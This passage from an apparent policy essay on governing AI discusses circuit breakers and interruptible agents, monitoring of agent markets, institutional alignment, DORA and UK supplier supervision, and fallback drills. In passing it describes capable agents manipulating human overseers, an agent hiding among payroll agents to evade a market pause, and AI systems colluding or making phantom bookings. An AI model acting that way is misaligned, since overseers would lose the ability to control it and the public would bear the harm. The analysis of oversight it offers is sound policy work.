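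The Act's systemic-risk rules place duties on the developer. They don't require a hospital to practise working without the model, or the developer to give customers enough warning before withdrawing it. The rules therefore mostly address the single-agent picture, although the term "systemic risk" suggests the infrastructure one.

### Four layers for a patchwork

If general ability arises from a network of agents, there may be no single model to ban or test. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for this case, each meant to catch some of what the others miss.

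*Market design* sets the rules under which agents deal with each other. One is a circuit breaker, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. If transactions suddenly speed up, or one group of agents takes an unusual share of the computing power, software raises their fees or slows them down. In an emergency, it pauses all non-essential activity until someone identifies the problem. Pausing a market for holiday bookings would be a nuisance. If a country's payroll ran through the same network, officials would have to decide beforehand whether payroll was essential, and an agent with bad goals would have a reason to hide among the payroll agents.

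*Baseline agent safety* covers the requirements every agent must meet before it can join the market. For example, authorised overseers must be able to interrupt any agent. Suppose an agent is buying parts for a factory and has passed some of the work to three others. If an overseer stops only the first agent, the others will keep ordering parts, so the system has to track everything an agent delegates. It also needs a safe way to restart the work after a false alarm.

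*Monitoring and oversight* includes trained people with the authority to investigate and intervene, but they could check only a small part of what happens. If agents made a million transactions a day and each took a person two minutes to check, checking them all would require more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want software to do most of the monitoring, and they warn that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the human overseers.

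*Regulatory mechanisms* come from outside the market. One is insurance with premiums that depend on risk. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, its owner should pay an annual premium of at least $100,000. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut that premium by $50,000, so the owner would have a reason to buy it. Insurance works less well when failures are correlated. If a thousand owners use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer owes $10 billion, which equals a hundred years of premiums from all of them.

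Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe interactions between agents more easily than what goes on inside a model. But their design requires the market to connect to the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure only through monitored channels. People already use AI in those places, where it is most useful. Claude, for example, became part of Maven without passing through any such channel.

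Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful developers could lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. A bank worried about its regulators seems likely to do so, but someone looking for a cheap flight seems less likely to.

The proposal also needs a central authority to register agents, trigger the circuit breakers and punish misconduct. Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might capture this authority and use it as a weapon. If that happened, the system meant to prevent a singleton could create something close to one, even in a world of many agents.

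### AI systems that check each other

Testing agents one at a time can't show how they will affect each other. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing AI services book restaurant tables in San Francisco. To secure seats for their users, the services learn to make phantom bookings. The restaurants' own AI responds by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its job. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI among people and other systems that adapt to it, which a fixed benchmark doesn't do.

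Evans and colleagues want to build rivalry into government. Developers commonly train models by having people correct their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot be extended to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which agents have defined roles and AI systems with different mandates check one another. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software unfairly rejects one group of applicants. A court's AI might check whether risk assessments made by another branch's AI meet constitutional standards.

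Otherwise, they argue, financial regulators will be sending business graduates with spreadsheets against trading platforms that use AI to collude. This is a strong practical argument, because people can't review thousands of decisions a second. It also has some support from the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which sellers colluded much less when a separate program monitored and fined them.

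Different mandates don't guarantee independent judgement, however. If the labour department's AI and the company's hiring software run on the same model, the auditor may miss the errors it is supposed to find. The government would need to buy its auditors from different developers and test whether they make different mistakes.

Institutional alignment could also increase dependence on AI. A labour department that relied on AI to audit employers would have to keep some human inspectors, or it could lose the ability to judge whether the AI was auditing well. Evans and colleagues want people to remain part of these institutions, but a person who only receives the results of two AIs checking each other has little influence. People would need the authority to settle disagreements between the systems and enough practice to do it well.

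### Suppliers that many banks share

Financial supervisors already have rules for one of the main problems in the embedded-power picture, a supplier whose failure would disrupt many institutions at once. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors combine the registers to identify the suppliers that matter most to the financial system.

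The first list of critical ICT third-party providers appeared on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). It has 19 companies, including cloud providers, data-centre operators and telecommunications firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Supervisors can examine how each company reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems (Morgan Lewis, 2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the staff at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company.

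Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names the first four, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle. They must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Supervisors oversee only the companies' services that are important to the whole financial sector, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

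Neither Britain's list of nine companies nor the EU's original list of 19 includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop AI and are on both lists, but supervisors designated them for their cloud services. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By late November, the Treasury had done so only for cloud providers.

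British financial firms already rely heavily on other companies' AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. High-materiality systems are the ones whose failure would matter most to a firm. The figure alone doesn't show how many of these systems run on the same model.

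Supervising the cloud providers helps a little, because banks can reach many models through them. But a data centre can run normally while a model is unavailable, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so a supervisor that checked only the servers would miss the problem.

An easy improvement would be to list the underlying model for every important technology contract in the register. Supervisors could then see how many products depend on one developer and decide whether to designate it. Hospitals and tax offices could keep similar registers, but they would need a supervisor to combine them.

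### A few developers or many

The two programmes conflict over how many organisations should have powerful AI. If only a few have it, governments can inspect it and switch it off more easily, but those organisations and their governments gain power over everyone else. Spreading it among many organisations means that no one can easily dominate the others, but the AI is also hard to control.

The best argument for concentration is that a single leak could cause a disaster. If each developer of a dangerous model has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of having it stolen, the chance that at least one of three developers loses its model in a given year is 14 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 64 per cent. Misuse also becomes more likely as access spreads. If one person in ten million would use the model to attempt mass murder, a billion users would include about a hundred such people,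 while a thousand carefully chosen partners would almost certainly include none.

A few developers could agree to slow down and check that they all did, which would be hopeless with thousands of developers. The government could also have a dangerous model withdrawn in an evening, as it did with Fable 5, unless people had already downloaded it.

Whoever controls access to the few models gains a great deal of power. The Center for American Progress article points out that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders have no good way to check as long as the framework is secret.

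In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He argues that wide access lets people defend their own computer systems, that competition makes monopoly less likely, and that developers can use each other's AIs to check their own. He thinks several competing closed models are much safer than one, and that adding open-weight models is safer still.

Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a single trustworthy AI. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. One reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make the world safer.

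The history is good evidence about what people do with unchecked power, but much weaker evidence about machines that could act by themselves, because the printing press and technologies like it could not. Naam accepts that attackers have an advantage for now and expects break-ins to get worse before defenders catch up. He would change his mind about concentration if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with supporters of concentration is therefore about what a single model could do, which dangerous-capability tests can help to settle.

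Naam's case also depends on customers being able to switch models easily, because having many suppliers does little to limit the power of any one of them if its customers can't leave. A company that rents a model by the token can switch easily, but the Pentagon needed about seven months.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published an argument for governing much more than the leading models. Millions of models, agents and applications are already in use, and they spread faster than governments can track them. Machines can copy themselves easily, work quickly and remember a great deal, so even ordinary intelligence can have large effects. The RAND author calls the whole collection a distributed superintelligence that already exists. This uses the word very loosely, as does Weyl's similar claim about corporations and markets.

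Nobody can inspect millions of models before release, and most of them are probably harmless in most uses. But supervisors can regulate the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI for important decisions, since these institutions are far fewer and, unlike models, can't be copied or downloaded.

Governments could combine the two programmes by letting a handful of closely inspected developers compete at the frontier, while everyone had access to older models that had shown no dangerous abilities. With five developers, the annual chance of theft in the earlier example would be 23 per cent, higher than with three but far lower than with 20. This would work only while the older models remained safe to release. If open models stay just months behind the frontier, governments would soon have to choose between letting a dangerous ability spread and restricting models that people expected to get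 for free.

### Measures that help under either picture

Some measures don't require governments to decide which picture is right.

| Measure | How it helps against a runaway AI | How it helps against dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallbacks | Officials can shut down a model without closing hospitals | Staff keep the skills to work without AI |
| Replaceable suppliers | Customers can give up a dangerous model sooner | One supplier has less power over its customers |
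| Incident reporting | Warnings about a model's behaviour reach others early | Supervisors can spot a fault that many institutions share |

Fallbacks matter even to someone who worries only about a runaway AI, because a government may hesitate to switch off a model that its hospitals need.

The main cost of a fallback is the work lost while practising it. Suppose an office with 200 staff switches off its AI for one day a year and gets 60 per cent of its normal work done. It loses 80 staff-days, worth $32,000 at $400 each. If a real failure lasted 15 working days, an office that had never practised might get nothing done and lose 3,000 staff-days. One that could still work at 60 per cent would lose 1,200, saving $720,000. The drill would therefore pay for itself if the chance of such a failure were above about 4.4 per cent a year. A hospital would have a stronger reason to practise, but would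 also have to make sure the drill didn't endanger patients.

Keeping suppliers replaceable costs money every year. Form3, one of Britain's critical third parties, runs its payment system on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. The equivalent for AI is to keep a second model tested, approved and connected. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes material that the FCA and the Bank of England published in September 2026 about AI for cyber defence. The material creates no new rules, but it suggests putting a layer of software between a firm and its models so that the firm can compare and swap them.

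The government office would have had to spend $5 million to gain $3 million from a new AI system. Suppose it had spent $300,000 a year for three years on keeping its records and software compatible with other systems, and this had held the cost of switching to $2 million. It would have spent $2.9 million in total to gain $3 million. The net gain would have been only $100,000, but the supplier would also have lost the power to impose almost $2 million in higher prices. The layer of software needs watching too, because whoever supplies it could become as hard to replace as the model.

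Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of the three, and it works best when supervisors combine the reports. Suppose five lenders use the same model and each normally receives about 100 complaints a month, until a faulty update raises this to 115. A single lender would see a number that high by chance about one month in 13, so it would probably ignore the increase. Together the lenders would have 575 complaints instead of 500, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand months. But supervisors would connect the increase to the model only if the lenders reported which model they used.

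Reports take staff time, and they can embarrass the company or reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone has fixed it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving access only to vetted overseers and monitoring systems. That keeps the flaws secret but leaves the public dependent on the overseers, so supervisors should publish the details once the danger has passed.

British financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans even when regulators supervise their suppliers, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes. A bank that runs drills, maintains a second model and reports every incident will have higher costs than a competitor that does none of these, so few banks are likely to do all three unless supervisors require it of all banks.
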